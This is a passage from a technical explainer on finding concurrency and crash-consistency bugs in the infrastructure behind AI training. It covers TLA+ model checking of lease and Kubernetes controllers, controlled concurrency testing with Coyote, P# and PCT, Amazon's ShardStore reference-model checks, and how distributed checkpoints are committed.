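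Epochs must also never repeat, even after a crash. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) used TLA+ to check a 2012 lease protocol and found safety errors in the original description. One variant of the model identifies an owner only by its machine, ignoring restarts. In this variant, TLC found a 43-state trace in which messages from before a machine's restart erased the lease it obtained afterwards, so two machines owned the same resource at once. The corrected protocol stores a restart count on disk, which gives each machine a new identity whenever it restarts.

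The repair above is incomplete even with unique epochs and an atomic comparison. Suppose the workers crash while A is stalled, and B has to restart them from step 0. The job saves checkpoints at timed intervals, and B's first is at step 90. Before B publishes it, A resumes and sets LATEST to 100. The storage service accepts this write because B hasn't yet written epoch 2 to the record. The cleaner then deletes every checkpoint below step 100, including B's at step 90. When B sets LATEST to 90 with a valid epoch, the record again points to a missing checkpoint.

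To prevent this, B should write its epoch into LATEST as soon as it takes over, before it reads which checkpoint to load. From then on, every write from A fails. The problem couldn't appear in the 20-state model, because its coordinators never restart the workers from an earlier step. The engineer could expose this second error by adding that behaviour to the model, without adding any machines.

### Why small models find so much

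Suppose each worker can be in one of five local states: starting, training, saving, failed or restarting. Three workers then have 5³ = 125 combinations of states, and 16 have 5¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹. For the 1,200 machines in ByteDance's cluster, the number of combinations has 839 digits. The protocol rules out some combinations, but messages in transit and the coordinator's own variables multiply the number that remain.

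If the workers are interchangeable, a checker can count how many are in each state without tracking which ones. That reduces the 125 combinations to 35, and the 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 4,845. But workers that hold different pieces of the model aren't fully interchangeable. A checkpoint that lacks worker 7's piece isn't equivalent to one that lacks worker 8's if only worker 8's piece has a backup.

Small models are still useful because many errors need only a few participants. The stale coordinator error can occur with just two coordinators, a cleaner and two new checkpoints, so a model checker can find it without modeling a thousand workers.

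*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on Kubernetes, the most popular open-source system for managing clusters. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, which it places on machines called nodes. The paper modelled six Kubernetes controllers, the programs that schedule, replace and remove pods, and checked them against eight cases based on real failures. Every failure appeared with at most 3 nodes and 6 pods. In one, the scheduler kept placing pods where another controller immediately evicted them. Users had reported this endless loop on 5 nodes with 10 pods, but Kivi reproduced it with 2 nodes and 4 pods.

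Kivi starts with the smallest sensible cluster and enlarges it step by step. It finished most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes. Without this approach, the checks were still running after 10,000 seconds, even for clusters of up to 50 nodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at a chosen size gives no absolute guarantee. Their eight cases are also failures that someone had already noticed and understood, so errors that appear only on a thousand nodes may be underrepresented.

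Some errors need more participants than a small model includes, such as the vote-counting bug in Microsoft's CCF, which involved seven nodes. Others depend on effects of scale that a small model would normally leave out. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening all the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. An orchestrator that declared a job dead after two minutes without progress would work on the smaller cluster but could restart the job forever on the larger one. A three-worker model would miss this unless the engineer made startup time depend on the number of workers.

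### Proofs for Kubernetes controllers

The nearest stronger result comes from *Anvil*, in which Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) built and verified three Kubernetes controllers, for the coordination service ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging tool FluentBit. Their verification covers running code and has no limit on the number of steps. A controller compares the cluster's actual state with a desired state and acts on any difference. ByteDance's orchestrator has something in common with these controllers, because it also uses Kubernetes resources to represent its training jobs.

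The central property is one of liveness. If the desired state stops changing, the cluster must eventually match it and then stay that way. Sun and colleagues write this as

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and d is a description of the desired state.

The property rules out a common bug. To set up ZooKeeper, a controller creates a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. Suppose it crashes after creating the service. If its code treats the existing service as evidence that the configuration also exists, the controller will never create the configuration after it restarts. An orchestrator could have the same bug if it reserved machines for a job, crashed before starting the workers, and later treated the reservation as evidence that the job was running.

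The proof must also handle stale requests. A controller may send a request, crash and restart with a new goal while the old request is still in transit. Kubernetes gives every stored object a version and checks it before applying an update, much like the conditional write above. Sun and colleagues include this check in their model of the cluster and prove that requests based on an old goal eventually leave the network.

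Building and verifying each controller took about 2.5 person-months, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for every line of code. The work exposed a crash bug in the team's early ZooKeeper controller and led them to find a similar one in the widely used controller they had used as a reference. Earlier researchers had injected faults into that controller extensively without finding the bug. Sun and colleagues then ran more than 1,800 tests on their verified controllers and found one more bug. The proof assumed that their hand-written description of ZooKeeper's interface was correct, but the description omitted some misconfigurations.

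The proof assumes that faults eventually stop, though they can happen any number of times before then. This fits large training clusters poorly, because a cluster with a failure every 18 minutes keeps having faults. In practice, the theorem means that the controller recovers if it gets a long enough period without faults, but it doesn't specify how long. If failures arrive independently at that average rate, a new one would interrupt about 43% of ten-minute recoveries. An engineer modelling an orchestrator should therefore allow failures during recovery, and probably check separately how long recovery takes.

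### Published models of training systems

Two searches of preprints found no TLA+ model of a training scheduler, elastic training (in which machines join and leave a running job) or how a training system commits a checkpoint. Models of these may still exist, because the searches didn't cover P models, code repositories or the wider web, and a company could have one without publishing it.

Researchers have model-checked some of the software that training orchestration runs on. *Specula*, the system that uses AI agents to write TLA+ models, has checked etcd, the database in which Kubernetes usually stores the cluster's state. However, ByteDance replaced etcd with an internal system, so its engineers would learn little about their own code from a check of etcd's public code.

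*Specula* may also reduce the work of writing the missing models. It reports that its developers' earlier hand-written specifications of real systems took months. Its agents now infer invariants from code, tests and bug reports, then try to reproduce each violation in the real program. Nobody seems to have published results from using them on a training orchestrator, but the method doesn't depend on the type of distributed system.

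Choosing the right invariant would still take care. When *Specula* examined the database MongoDB, the textbook rule that committed data must be on disk did not apply, because MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. ByteDance's training system also keeps copies in memory, copying checkpoints to other machines at every step, so its engineers would have to specify which machines can fail together before they could say whether a checkpoint is safe. They would also need an invariant that every worker restarts from the same step, since a crash might interrupt the copying after only some workers have finished.

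### What the model leaves out

In the worked example, a checkpoint is represented only by a number, such as 100. The formal model contains no weights, so model checking cannot detect a training program that computes the wrong gradient. Finding that kind of error requires separate tests of the arithmetic.

Model checking misses silent hardware corruption for the same reason. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to bad numerical results from seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. To find such machines, Meta runs the same deterministic training job on many servers and looks for checkpoints that differ. ByteDance has a similar test, partly because Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults.

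A typical TLA+ model also can't detect slow workers, because it has no clock. A worker that takes an hour over a step looks the same as one that takes a second. This helps when checking safety, because the model covers every possible delay, including A's long stall. But the model can't show that a job is running at half speed, or whether a 30-second timeout is too short. Engineers can add time to a model, as Trencséni did to check how long leases should last, but every clock adds states. ByteDance looks for slow machines while the job runs. When performance drops, its system checks every 10 seconds what all the training processes are doing, compares them, and flags the group of machines with the most outliers. After five rounds, it removes the group flagged most often.

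## How can concurrency bugs be found in the running code?

Engineers can run the real program under a tool that decides which thread takes each step. This technique, controlled concurrency testing, lets them try many orders of events and replay a failing one exactly. It avoids the main weakness of model checking, which is that the code may differ from the model. However, it covers only the inputs in the tests and usually only a sample of the possible orders. Microsoft has found serious bugs in Azure storage software this way. In a training system, the technique suits job controllers and similar services much better than it suits the code that drives the accelerators.

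### Taking over the scheduler

*Industrial-Strength Controlled Concurrency Testing for C# Programs with Coyote* (Deligiannis, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's tool for C#. Coyote first rewrites the compiled program, inserting a call to its test engine wherever the program starts a task (C#'s unit of concurrent work), waits for one, or takes or releases a lock. At each of these scheduling points, the engine blocks the running task, works out which tasks could proceed, and lets exactly one of them continue to its next scheduling point.

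The engine runs the same test many times with different choices. If an assertion fails, Coyote saves the list of choices so a developer can replay that run with a debugger attached, as often as needed.

Where a tool puts scheduling points affects which bugs it can find. Coyote doesn't track ordinary memory accesses, so in the counter example without a lock, it would put no scheduling point between a read and the write that follows, and would miss the lost update. Engineers need a separate race detector to find errors of this kind.

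### Exhaustive search, random search and simulation

Loom, an open-source tool for Rust, is designed to try every order that could affect the result of a small test. If none of them fails, the test is correct for that input. Exhaustive tools skip equivalent orders. For example, when two neighbouring steps touch unrelated data, swapping them changes nothing, so the tool needs to run only one of the two orders. The number of orders still grows too fast for large programs, and Deligiannis and colleagues say that exhaustive tools have mostly been useful for locks and concurrent data structures. Some of these tools also cover weak memory effects, in which one thread sees another's writes out of order. A scheduler that only runs one thread at a time never produces these effects.

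Coyote and Shuttle, a Rust tool from AWS, instead sample the possible orders at random. This lets them test much larger pieces of code, but they can miss a bug that appears only in an order they didn't try.

Deterministic simulation extends the control from the threads of one program to a whole distributed system. Brooker and Desai describe how AWS runs such a system on a single-threaded simulator that controls thread scheduling, timing and message delivery. A test can crash one participant at a chosen stage of a protocol, or repeat an order of events that once caused a bug. The simulator can also pick orders at random or try all of them. AWS has released some of this work in the open-source projects Shuttle and turmoil. Many experienced distributed-systems developers have never used the technique when they join AWS.

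### The odds of hitting a bug

The simplest random scheduler picks a thread at random at every step. In the two-process counter, this exposes the lost update in half of all runs if there is a scheduling point between the read and the write. But if a bug requires one thread to take 50 steps before another takes its first, random picks produce that order only about once in 2⁵⁰ runs.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, presents probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), an algorithm that makes far fewer random choices. PCT gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. It also picks a few steps at random as change points. When a thread reaches one, its priority drops below all the initial priorities.

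The number of change points depends on the bug's depth, d, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee the bug. A bug in which one thread uses an object before another has created it has depth 1. The lost update has depth 2, because each process must read before the other writes. A deadlock in which two threads each hold a lock that the other needs also has depth 2.

For a program with at most n threads and k steps, PCT uses d − 1 change points, and a single run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

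1 / (n · k^(d−1))

In the worst case, one particular thread has to start with the lowest priority, which has probability 1/n, and each of the d − 1 change points has to fall on one particular step, which has probability 1/k. The choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

With 4 threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run is guaranteed at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the bug. The chance of missing it in 12,000 independent runs is at most (1 − 1/4,000)^12,000, or about 5%. A bug of depth 3 would need 12 million runs for the same confidence.

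The real odds are often better. For the counter, with two processes and four steps, the formula gives 1 in 8, but PCT actually loses an update in 1 run out of 4, because it doesn't matter which process gets interrupted. Burckhardt and colleagues measured how often a run exposed known bugs, running each program a million times:

| Program | Depth | Stress test under heavy load | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
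|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (scientific benchmark) | 1 | 0.7% | 49% | 50% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 2 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 2 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

The Barnes result falls slightly short of the guarantee because the tool sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems to be waiting in a loop. Otherwise, such a thread could run forever and keep the others from making progress. The Pbzip2 result is unusually good because the tool always delays the main thread's exit, which satisfies one of the two constraints. The tool also found one previously unknown bug each in Firefox and Internet Explorer.

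The guarantee assumes that the test has an input that can trigger the bug, that n and k are not underestimates, and that the scheduler controls every relevant step. An assertion, a crash or some other check also has to reveal the bug when it happens. The tester has to guess d, since nobody knows the depth of an undiscovered bug. The 5% is the chance of missing a particular bug that exists. The chance that a program still contains a bug after passing every test run also depends on how many bugs it had to begin with.

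### A repair that never happened

Before Coyote, Microsoft had P#, an extension of C# for building and testing programs made of state machines that exchange messages. *Uncovering Bugs in Distributed Storage Systems during Testing (not in Production!)* (2016) describes how Deligiannis, McCutchen and colleagues used P# in three Azure projects to test real code against a simplified model of its surroundings.

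The best-documented case is a storage system that was still in development. It keeps three copies of each block of data on different machines, and a manager program orders a new copy when a machine fails. For months, long stress tests occasionally ended with a missing copy that the manager never replaced, and the developers couldn't find out why.

A test harness of 684 lines ran the real manager, which was almost 20,000 lines of code. The harness replaced the storage machines, the network and the timers with simple models, and P# controlled when each message arrived and each timer fired. P# checked the liveness property that the manager eventually replaces every lost copy. No test can run forever, so P# reported a violation if a copy was still missing at the end of a very long run.

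P# found the bug in about ten seconds. A machine failed, and the manager correctly reduced its count of copies from three to two. Then a delayed report arrived from the failed machine, listing the data it used to hold. The manager raised the count back to three and never ordered a repair. If this happened two more times, all the copies would be gone while the manager's records still showed three. After the developers fixed the bug, P# completed 100,000 more runs in a few minutes and found nothing.

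The harness took about two weeks of part-time work. Like Munteanu at Amazon, the developers had a head start, because they knew the symptom and suspected the manager. But they didn't know the cause, and months of stress testing hadn't revealed it.

The second project was a library that moves data from one table to another while programs keep using the data. Its developers wrote the harness alongside the code, and each came to about 2,270 lines. The harness sent the same random operations to the library and to a simple reference table, and compared the answers. Within seconds, P# exposed one of the bugs, which the developers had introduced after sketching a proof that a certain kind of read was correct. The proof assumed that the migration only copied rows, but the developers later made it delete the old rows as well, so a read could miss a row.

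Deligiannis and colleagues later put 11 bugs into the library, eight that had occurred during development and three they had invented. The standard harness found seven in 100,000 runs. Tests written with the right input found the other four quickly, so the harness had missed them because of its random inputs. The scheduler also affected how long bugs took to find. One took 35 minutes with a random scheduler and 7 seconds with one based on PCT, while another took more than twice as long with the PCT-based scheduler as with the random one.

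The third project took the most work. P#'s developers spent five months modelling Service Fabric, a Microsoft platform for running replicated services, so that many teams could test against the same model. When they published, they reported only one problem found with the model in a real service, a crash that the service's developers had not yet confirmed.

### Coyote's record, and whether it is still alive

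P# grew into Coyote, which works on ordinary C# code. The 2023 paper by Deligiannis and colleagues describes tests of an Azure service with 54,000 lines of code, whose engineers already ran Coyote routinely. In an intermediate version of the service, 21 of 111 tests failed under at least one scheduler. Random picks made 9 of the 21 fail, PCT 13, and a version of PCT adapted to C# tasks 17. Ordinary PCT caught fewer than the adapted version because C# often splits one task into many, and ordinary PCT gives each piece a new random priority. The adapted version gives the pieces the same priority. Running the 21 tests 1,000 times each took about 50 minutes on a 16-core machine. At that speed, the 12,000 runs in the example above would take about half an hour.

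The paper also reports that Microsoft ran at least three million seconds of Coyote tests in each of the previous 12 months. That is about 35 days of testing a month, slightly more than one process could do running continuously. The tests failed around 10,000 times a month, though one bug can cause many failures. Microsoft says on Coyote's package page that the tool has found hundreds of concurrency bugs before they reached production, but doesn't list them.

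Coyote is still available in 2026, but it shows little sign of active maintenance. In February 2026, the newest release was from March 2024, and Microsoft offered it "as-is", without formal support. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, dates the last code change to December 2024 and shows no issue activity in the three months before August 2025. Some Azure teams may well still use Coyote, since a stable tool can go a long time without changes. Microsoft says on the project page that critical Azure services have adopted it, but that page was last modified in June 2022, so it is not evidence of current use.

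### Which parts of a training system could run under control

Microsoft's projects in these papers are storage, data migration and other cloud services, so applying the tools to AI training is an inference from how they work. A replay is reliable only if the program does the same thing whenever the scheduler makes the same choices, so Coyote's users have to avoid tests that branch on the current time or read files that something else may change.

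A training process breaks this rule in many places. Its Python code calls C++ libraries that start their own threads. It also exchanges data with other machines through a communication library and launches work that runs asynchronously on accelerators. Coyote can't rewrite such native code. It can treat a call into it as a single step and wait for the call to finish, but it may then be unable to reproduce a failure. Much of the concurrency in training would be inside those calls. The results of arithmetic can also vary, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

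A team could replace the communication library with a stand-in that blocks each process until all the others have made the matching call. The tool might then find an order of events that leaves two processes waiting for each other forever, but it couldn't find a bug inside the real library.

The parts around the training process are easier to isolate because an engineer can test the real code against simple stand-ins, as the Azure developers did.

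| Real code under test | Stand-ins | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Job controller | Workers, timers, storage | The latest-checkpoint record always names a checkpoint that exists |
| Checkpoint writer | Small arrays as weights, storage in memory | Every published checkpoint comes from a single step |
| Data-loading service | Workers that request data and sometimes crash | The finished run has used every record exactly once |

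The job controller most resembles Azure's storage manager, which went wrong because of a late message from a machine it had already declared dead. The stalled coordinator in the previous section is a similar case. Its error requires roughly three ordering constraints: coordinator A saves its checkpoint before B takes over, B publishes before the cleaner runs, and the cleaner finishes before A publishes. In a test with four threads and 200 steps, PCT would guarantee at least a 1 in 160,000 chance of finding the error in each run, so 480,000 runs would leave at most a 5% chance of missing it. Those runs would probably take less than an hour at the speed of the Azure storage harness.

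A model checker finds the same design error almost immediately. The test is worth adding because it can catch mistakes that exist only in the code. For example, a programmer might implement a read followed by a separate write when the design requires the storage service to compare epochs and write in one step.

If a checkpoint writer copies the weights in a background thread while training continues, the copy could mix values from two steps. A tool with Coyote's scheduling points would miss this bug, because the copying consists of ordinary memory accesses. To catch it, the engineer would have to add scheduling points by hand between the pieces of the copy.

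Each tool also works only with certain languages. Coyote's C# version, for example, can't control a job controller written in Python or Go. These tools also take a lot of work to maintain. Coyote has 45,000 lines of code, plus 38,000 lines of tests. By 2023, CHESS, an earlier Microsoft tool for C#, was no longer usable, and the framework it relied on to intercept threads had lost support. A team writing a new controller could avoid much of this work by keeping the controller's decisions in single-threaded code that receives every message, clock reading and storage reply from outside. A small simulator could then supply those inputs in any order and repeat a failure from the same random seed, without rewriting the program.

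## How does Amazon check the software that stores S3 data?

S3's engineers check ShardStore, the program that keeps customers' data on each disk, by comparing it with a much smaller program that defines the right answers. They give both programs the same random operations and simulate crashes. In separate tests, they control the order in which threads run. Bornholt and colleagues reported in 2021 that these checks had stopped 16 issues before they reached production. Most of the checks cover only a sample of the code's possible behaviors, and none tests crashes and concurrency together.

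### How ShardStore keeps data on a disk

S3 stores customers' objects as shards and keeps copies on several machines. On each disk, an independent instance of ShardStore takes a shard's identifier and returns its data. ShardStore divides the disk into tens of thousands of contiguous regions called extents and writes chunks of data to each extent one after another. A write pointer marks the next free position in each extent.

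This makes writing fast, but it complicates deletion because ShardStore can't reuse a gap in the middle of an extent. A background task called reclamation copies the chunks still in use to another extent, then moves the old extent's write pointer back to the start, which makes everything left on the old extent unreadable.

An index records which chunks belong to each shard. It is a log-structured merge tree, which collects new entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches. Another background task, compaction, writes these batches and merges old ones. The batches are also stored as chunks on extents, so reclamation sometimes has to move parts of the index too.

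All this movement makes crashes dangerous. If a program saves a shard by writing the index entry before the data, a crash between the two writes leaves an entry that points to missing data. Writing the data first means that such a crash leaves only unreferenced data, which reclamation can remove. Crash consistency, the guarantee that stored data is in an allowed state after a crash at any moment, depends on doing these writes in the right order.

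ShardStore's engineers state the required order in the code. Every write to disk goes through one operation, which in simplified form is

```
append(data, dependency) -> dependency
```

The dependency passed in represents earlier writes, and ShardStore doesn't send the new data to disk until those writes are on disk. The dependency returned represents the new write, and the code can pass it to later calls. Saving one shard takes three writes: the data, the index entry, and a record of where the new piece of the index is. ShardStore also has to save the write pointer of each extent it writes to. The dependencies form a graph, and ShardStore can combine or reorder writes as long as it keeps the order the graph requires. For example, if two shards go to the same extent, one disk operation can write both.

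Bornholt and colleagues don't expect a crash-consistency error on a single machine to lose customers' data, because S3 has other copies, but they want to avoid the heavy network and disk traffic needed to rebuild the machine's data from them. The copies are less reassuring when many machines crash together, since machines running the same version share its bugs. A 2021 AWS blog post, *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, lists power failures across a whole Availability Zone (a separate group of data centres) among the scenarios the checks cover.

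### Why a hash map can specify the index

A reference model is a small, simple program that defines the correct answers for a larger one. For the index, the reference model is a hash map, a standard data structure that stores a value under each key. It can stand in for the tree because callers can only store, look up and delete entries, and a lookup in either one should return the last value stored under that key, or nothing if the key is absent. The batches, merges and disk layout make the real index fast and durable, but they should never change what a lookup returns.

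| Operation | Hash map | What the real index does |
|---|---|---|
| Put(7, A) | 7 → A | Keeps the entry in memory |
| Clean reboot | 7 → A | Writes the entry to disk, restarts and reads it back |
| Put(7, B) | 7 → B | Keeps the new entry in memory, with the old one still on disk |
| Reclaim | 7 → B | Moves chunks to another extent and updates the pointers to them |
| Get(7) | Returns B | Has to find B before the older A |

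The reboot and the reclamation don't change the hash map. The test includes them to check that they have no visible effect on the real index either. One of the 16 issues was an error of this kind, in which the index didn't save its metadata correctly at shutdown if an extent had been reset.

The team first wrote reference models in specification languages such as Alloy and planned to build tools to compare them with the code. After the experts discussed long-term maintenance with ShardStore's engineers, the team decided to write the models in Rust, the language ShardStore is written in. They gave up some expressive power and ready-made checking tools, but an engineer can now change the code and its specification together, and a reviewer can read both. Engineers also use the models in place of real components in ordinary unit tests. For example, a test of the layer above the index can use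 the hash map instead of the real tree. Engineers often have to update the model to test a new feature.

The team also wrote a model for each internal component rather than a single one for ShardStore's public interface. This required more specifications, but Bornholt and colleagues think a single model would have caught fewer bugs. Calling a component directly makes it easier to create rare situations and to trace failures.

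### Comparing answers on random operations

The first check covers runs with one operation at a time and no crashes. A property-based testing tool generates a random sequence of operations, and the test applies each one to both the real component and its model. It compares their results, then checks that both hold the same keys and values. The disk is simulated in memory for speed and repeatability, but all the code above it is production code. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before each deployment.

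Most test runs would be wasted if the inputs were purely random. If the test chose 32-bit keys uniformly, a lookup after 20 puts would have about a 1 in 200 million chance of finding a stored key. The test therefore favours keys it has already stored. It also favours data sizes close to that of a disk page, where the team often finds bugs. Engineers tried copying the mix of requests and object sizes seen in production, but this had no effect. They now add a bias only when measurements show that it helps, because each bias builds in an assumption about where the bugs are.

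When a test fails, the tool tries to shorten the sequence by removing operations or reducing numbers, keeping each change if the test still fails. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes, and wrote 226 KiB of data. The tool shortened it to six operations, including one crash, that wrote two bytes. Like replay, this needs repeatable runs, so the engineers had to watch for hidden sources of randomness, such as Rust's standard hash map, which can list its contents in a different order on each run.

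The tests can also make a disk operation fail. The model doesn't track which parts of an interrupted operation took effect, so after such a failure the test allows a lookup to return nothing, but never the wrong data. The team also runs the tests without disk failures to catch bugs that this looser check could miss.

### What must survive a crash

After a crash, the real store may legitimately have lost some recent writes that the model still contains. The second check therefore uses the dependencies to decide which differences to allow. It tests two properties:

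- **Persistence:** if a dependency reported before the crash that a write was safely on disk, the data must be readable afterwards, unless a later saved operation has replaced it.
- **Forward progress:** after a normal shutdown, every dependency must report that its write is safely on disk.

A store that never reported any write as saved could lose everything in a crash and still satisfy the persistence property. The forward progress property rules out such a store. Neither property limits how long ShardStore waits before reporting a write as saved, so a graph with unnecessary dependencies would pass.

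For example, the test might store a value under key 0, flush the index to disk, store another value under key 1 and crash without saving anything more. If key 0's dependency reported that the write was saved, looking up key 0 after the restart must return the right value, but key 1 may be missing.

For each component, the test usually chooses whether all or none of its in-memory data reaches disk before the crash. This misses many states in which only some of a component's disk blocks were written, although random flushes earlier in the sequence produce some of these states. The team also built a version that tries every combination of blocks, but they don't run it by default because it was much slower and found no additional bugs.

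### Issue #10: a random identifier that looked like a marker

This check caught an error in a planned change to reclamation. Each chunk on disk starts with the two-byte marker M, followed by a random identifier, the chunk's length, the data, and the identifier again. If the two copies of the identifier don't match, reclamation treats the chunk as damaged.

Suppose the last two bytes of a chunk's closing identifier spill onto the next page. A crash then loses that page but keeps the first. After the restart, ShardStore writes a second chunk from the start of the lost page:

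```
               page 0                          | page 1
Before crash:  M  ID1  length  data  ID1 start | ID1 end
After crash:   M  ID1  length  data  ID1 start | (lost)
Second chunk:  M  ID1  length  data  ID1 start | M  ID2  length  data  ID2
```

So far nothing is wrong, because ShardStore never reported the first chunk as saved and the second is safely on disk. But if the lost end of the first identifier happened to equal M, the second chunk's marker completes that identifier. Reclamation then accepts the first chunk as valid and continues scanning from that chunk's end, just past the second chunk's marker. The scan doesn't account for overlapping chunks, so reclamation misses the second chunk, leaves it behind and resets the extent. This loses data that ShardStore had reported as saved, which violates persistence.

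The developer found this error by running the tests locally, before submitting the change for review. Murat Demirbas, an AWS colleague who summarised the work of Bornholt and colleagues on his blog, was very surprised that an automated test could catch it, but the odds are less extreme than they look. A random identifier has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending with two given bytes. If only one byte spills over, it has to match only the first byte of the marker, and the chance of that is 1 in 256. The bias towards data sizes near the page size probably also made the spill common.

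### Issue #14: compaction against reclamation

The third check tests the software with several threads running at once, but without crashes. The goal is linearizability, which means that each operation appears to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end. Every answer must be one that the reference model could give if the same operations ran one at a time. The engineers use Loom to try every order of the threads' steps in small pieces of critical code, and Shuttle to sample orders in larger tests. The largest tests have over a million steps.

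One Loom test runs three threads on the index. The first reclaims an extent, the second compacts the index, and the third overwrites some keys and reads them back. It exposed this sequence:

1. Compaction writes a new piece of the index to extent 0 but hasn't yet recorded its location.
2. Reclamation starts on extent 0 and moves the two pieces that the records mention to extent 2.
3. It finds no record of the new piece, so it treats the piece as garbage and resets the extent.
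4. Compaction resumes and records the location of the piece that no longer exists.

The index entries in that piece are lost. As with the two-process counter, one thread acts between another thread's two steps. The engineers fixed the bug by making compaction lock the extent until it has recorded the new location. Rust's compiler prevents unsynchronised access to the same memory in ordinary code, but it can't detect that these two steps must happen as one.

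### Sixteen issues and 8,872 lines

| Check | Lines of test code | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time, no crashes | 4,860 | 5 |
| One operation at a time, with crashes | 2,661 | 5 |
| Concurrent operations, no crashes | 901 | 6 |

The reference models add only 450 lines, bringing the models and checks together to 8,872 lines for an implementation of 44,048. That is 20% of the implementation's size, the figure Bornholt and colleagues give. Ordinary unit and integration tests add another 19,540 lines. AWS's blog post describes the overhead as about 13% more code on top of the implementation, but 13% is roughly the models and checks' share of the whole code base, including tests.

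Most of the 16 issues could have lost data or stored it incorrectly, and one was a deadlock. Two were errors in the reference models. One model reused chunk locations that other code treated as unique. A failed comparison shows that the model and the code behave differently, but an engineer still has to work out which is wrong.

Bornholt and colleagues say that some of these issues had evaded traditional tests, but they don't report a comparison for each, so it is hard to tell how many ordinary testing would have caught. The total may also leave out issues caught early in development. They say it includes only issues that reached the automated build system, and that developers told them of others caught before then. But they also describe #10 and #14 as caught before code review, so it isn't clear which early catches the total includes.

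Experts in formal methods wrote the first models and tests. By 2021, engineers without that background had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test harnesses. This is a crude measure, according to the paper, because changing one word in a line counts as much as writing the whole line. More informatively, three engineers had each written more than 100 lines of these tests, and four had written new concurrency tests for their own code. In a later talk, Bornholt and colleagues reported that a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks.

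### What the checks leave out

The team had found no effective automated way to test crashes during concurrent operations. All three checks could therefore miss an error that needed both a crash, like issue #10, and two threads, like issue #14. Such an error might arise if the machine crashed while compaction and reclamation were both partway through changing the index.

The property-based tests also don't cover running out of disk space. A test that fills the disk would have to distinguish a space leak in ShardStore from too much data being written. That depends on how much extra space the metadata, checksums and alignment should take, which a hash map doesn't represent.

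Bornholt and colleagues describe one bug that the checks should have caught but didn't. An engineer had added a cache to a component, and all the tests configured it to be very large. Almost every lookup found its data in the cache, so the tests rarely ran the code for a cache miss. When someone later introduced a bug into that code, the tests passed, and a human reviewer found it. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests caught the bug. This was one reason the team began measuring which parts of the code the tests reach.

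In 2021 the team was still working on checks for message parsing, request routing and some of the operations that S3's control plane uses. They knew of no bug that had got past the checks into production, but said they couldn't rule one out. In AWS's blog post, two of the same engineers claim "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof. The missed cache bug suggests that the paper's more cautious description is more accurate.

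The team used stronger tools for two narrower problems. They proved that the code that reads data structures from disk can't crash on any sequence of bytes up to a certain length, and they tested it on longer random sequences. They also run ShardStore's tests under Miri, an interpreter that detects some kinds of invalid memory use in Rust code that the compiler doesn't fully check.

### What AWS has said since 2021

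Andy Warfield, a senior S3 engineer and co-author of the original paper, gives the most useful later account in *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (All Things Distributed, 2023). He writes that the checks apply to every commit, that ordinary engineers help maintain the specification, and that the practice has lasted as new people joined the team. The team had chosen Rust models largely so that the checks would continue after the experts were no longer involved.

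Warfield also says that, alongside these checks, an engineer whose change could affect the safety of stored data writes a summary of the change, lists everything that might go wrong and explains how the change withstands each threat. This review can cover risks that the automated tests don't, but only if someone thinks of them.

In 2025, Brooker and Desai called ShardStore the most notable single example of a lightweight method at AWS but gave no new results. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) says that engineers have rewritten S3's disk storage in Rust and that S3 holds more than 500 trillion objects. It describes automated proofs that run when engineers change S3's index subsystem, which is a separate service from ShardStore's internal index, but doesn't mention ShardStore's own checks. It also describes services that continuously inspect every stored byte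 and start repairs when they find damage, which gives S3 a further defence if the checks miss a storage bug.

None of these accounts updates the count of 16 issues. They also don't cover whether a bug has since reached production or whether the team has found a way to test crashes and concurrency together.

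## Would a saved checkpoint survive a crash?

A checkpoint survives a crash if every piece of it reaches safe storage before the job writes the file that lists the pieces. PyTorch's documented procedure follows this order. A checkpoint can still be faulty if the job counts a piece as saved too early, if it overwrites an older checkpoint in place, or if the numbers were wrong before it saved them. The test proposed below would use a small reference model, as Amazon does for ShardStore, to check for the first two problems.

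### How a job writes a checkpoint

Each worker process, or rank, usually saves only its own part of the model, called a shard. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* library (2022, documentation last updated July 2026) produces at least one file per rank. Each rank plans what it will write, a coordinator rank combines the plans, and then all the ranks write their data. Finally, the coordinator writes a metadata file, or manifest, which marks the checkpoint as successful and tells a loader where to find each piece. NVIDIA's *core.dist checkpointing.strategies.filesystem async*, a documentation page for its Megatron training software, describes the same order, with the final step coming after all ranks have finished saving.

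Training would lose a lot of time if it stopped until every file was in storage, so many jobs copy their state from the GPUs to the host machine's ordinary memory. Training then resumes while a background process writes the copy to storage. PyTorch's asynchronous save signals the caller when the copy to memory is complete and again when the upload is complete. Until the second signal, the checkpoint still depends on the machine's memory.

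*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's checkpointing system. Each rank writes one file each for the model, the optimizer and other state, and some ranks also write files for the data loader. Saving a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs therefore produces at least 26,880 files, plus one manifest. Each save paused training for about 0.6 seconds but took 51 seconds to complete. A crash during those 51 seconds sends the job back to the previous checkpoint.

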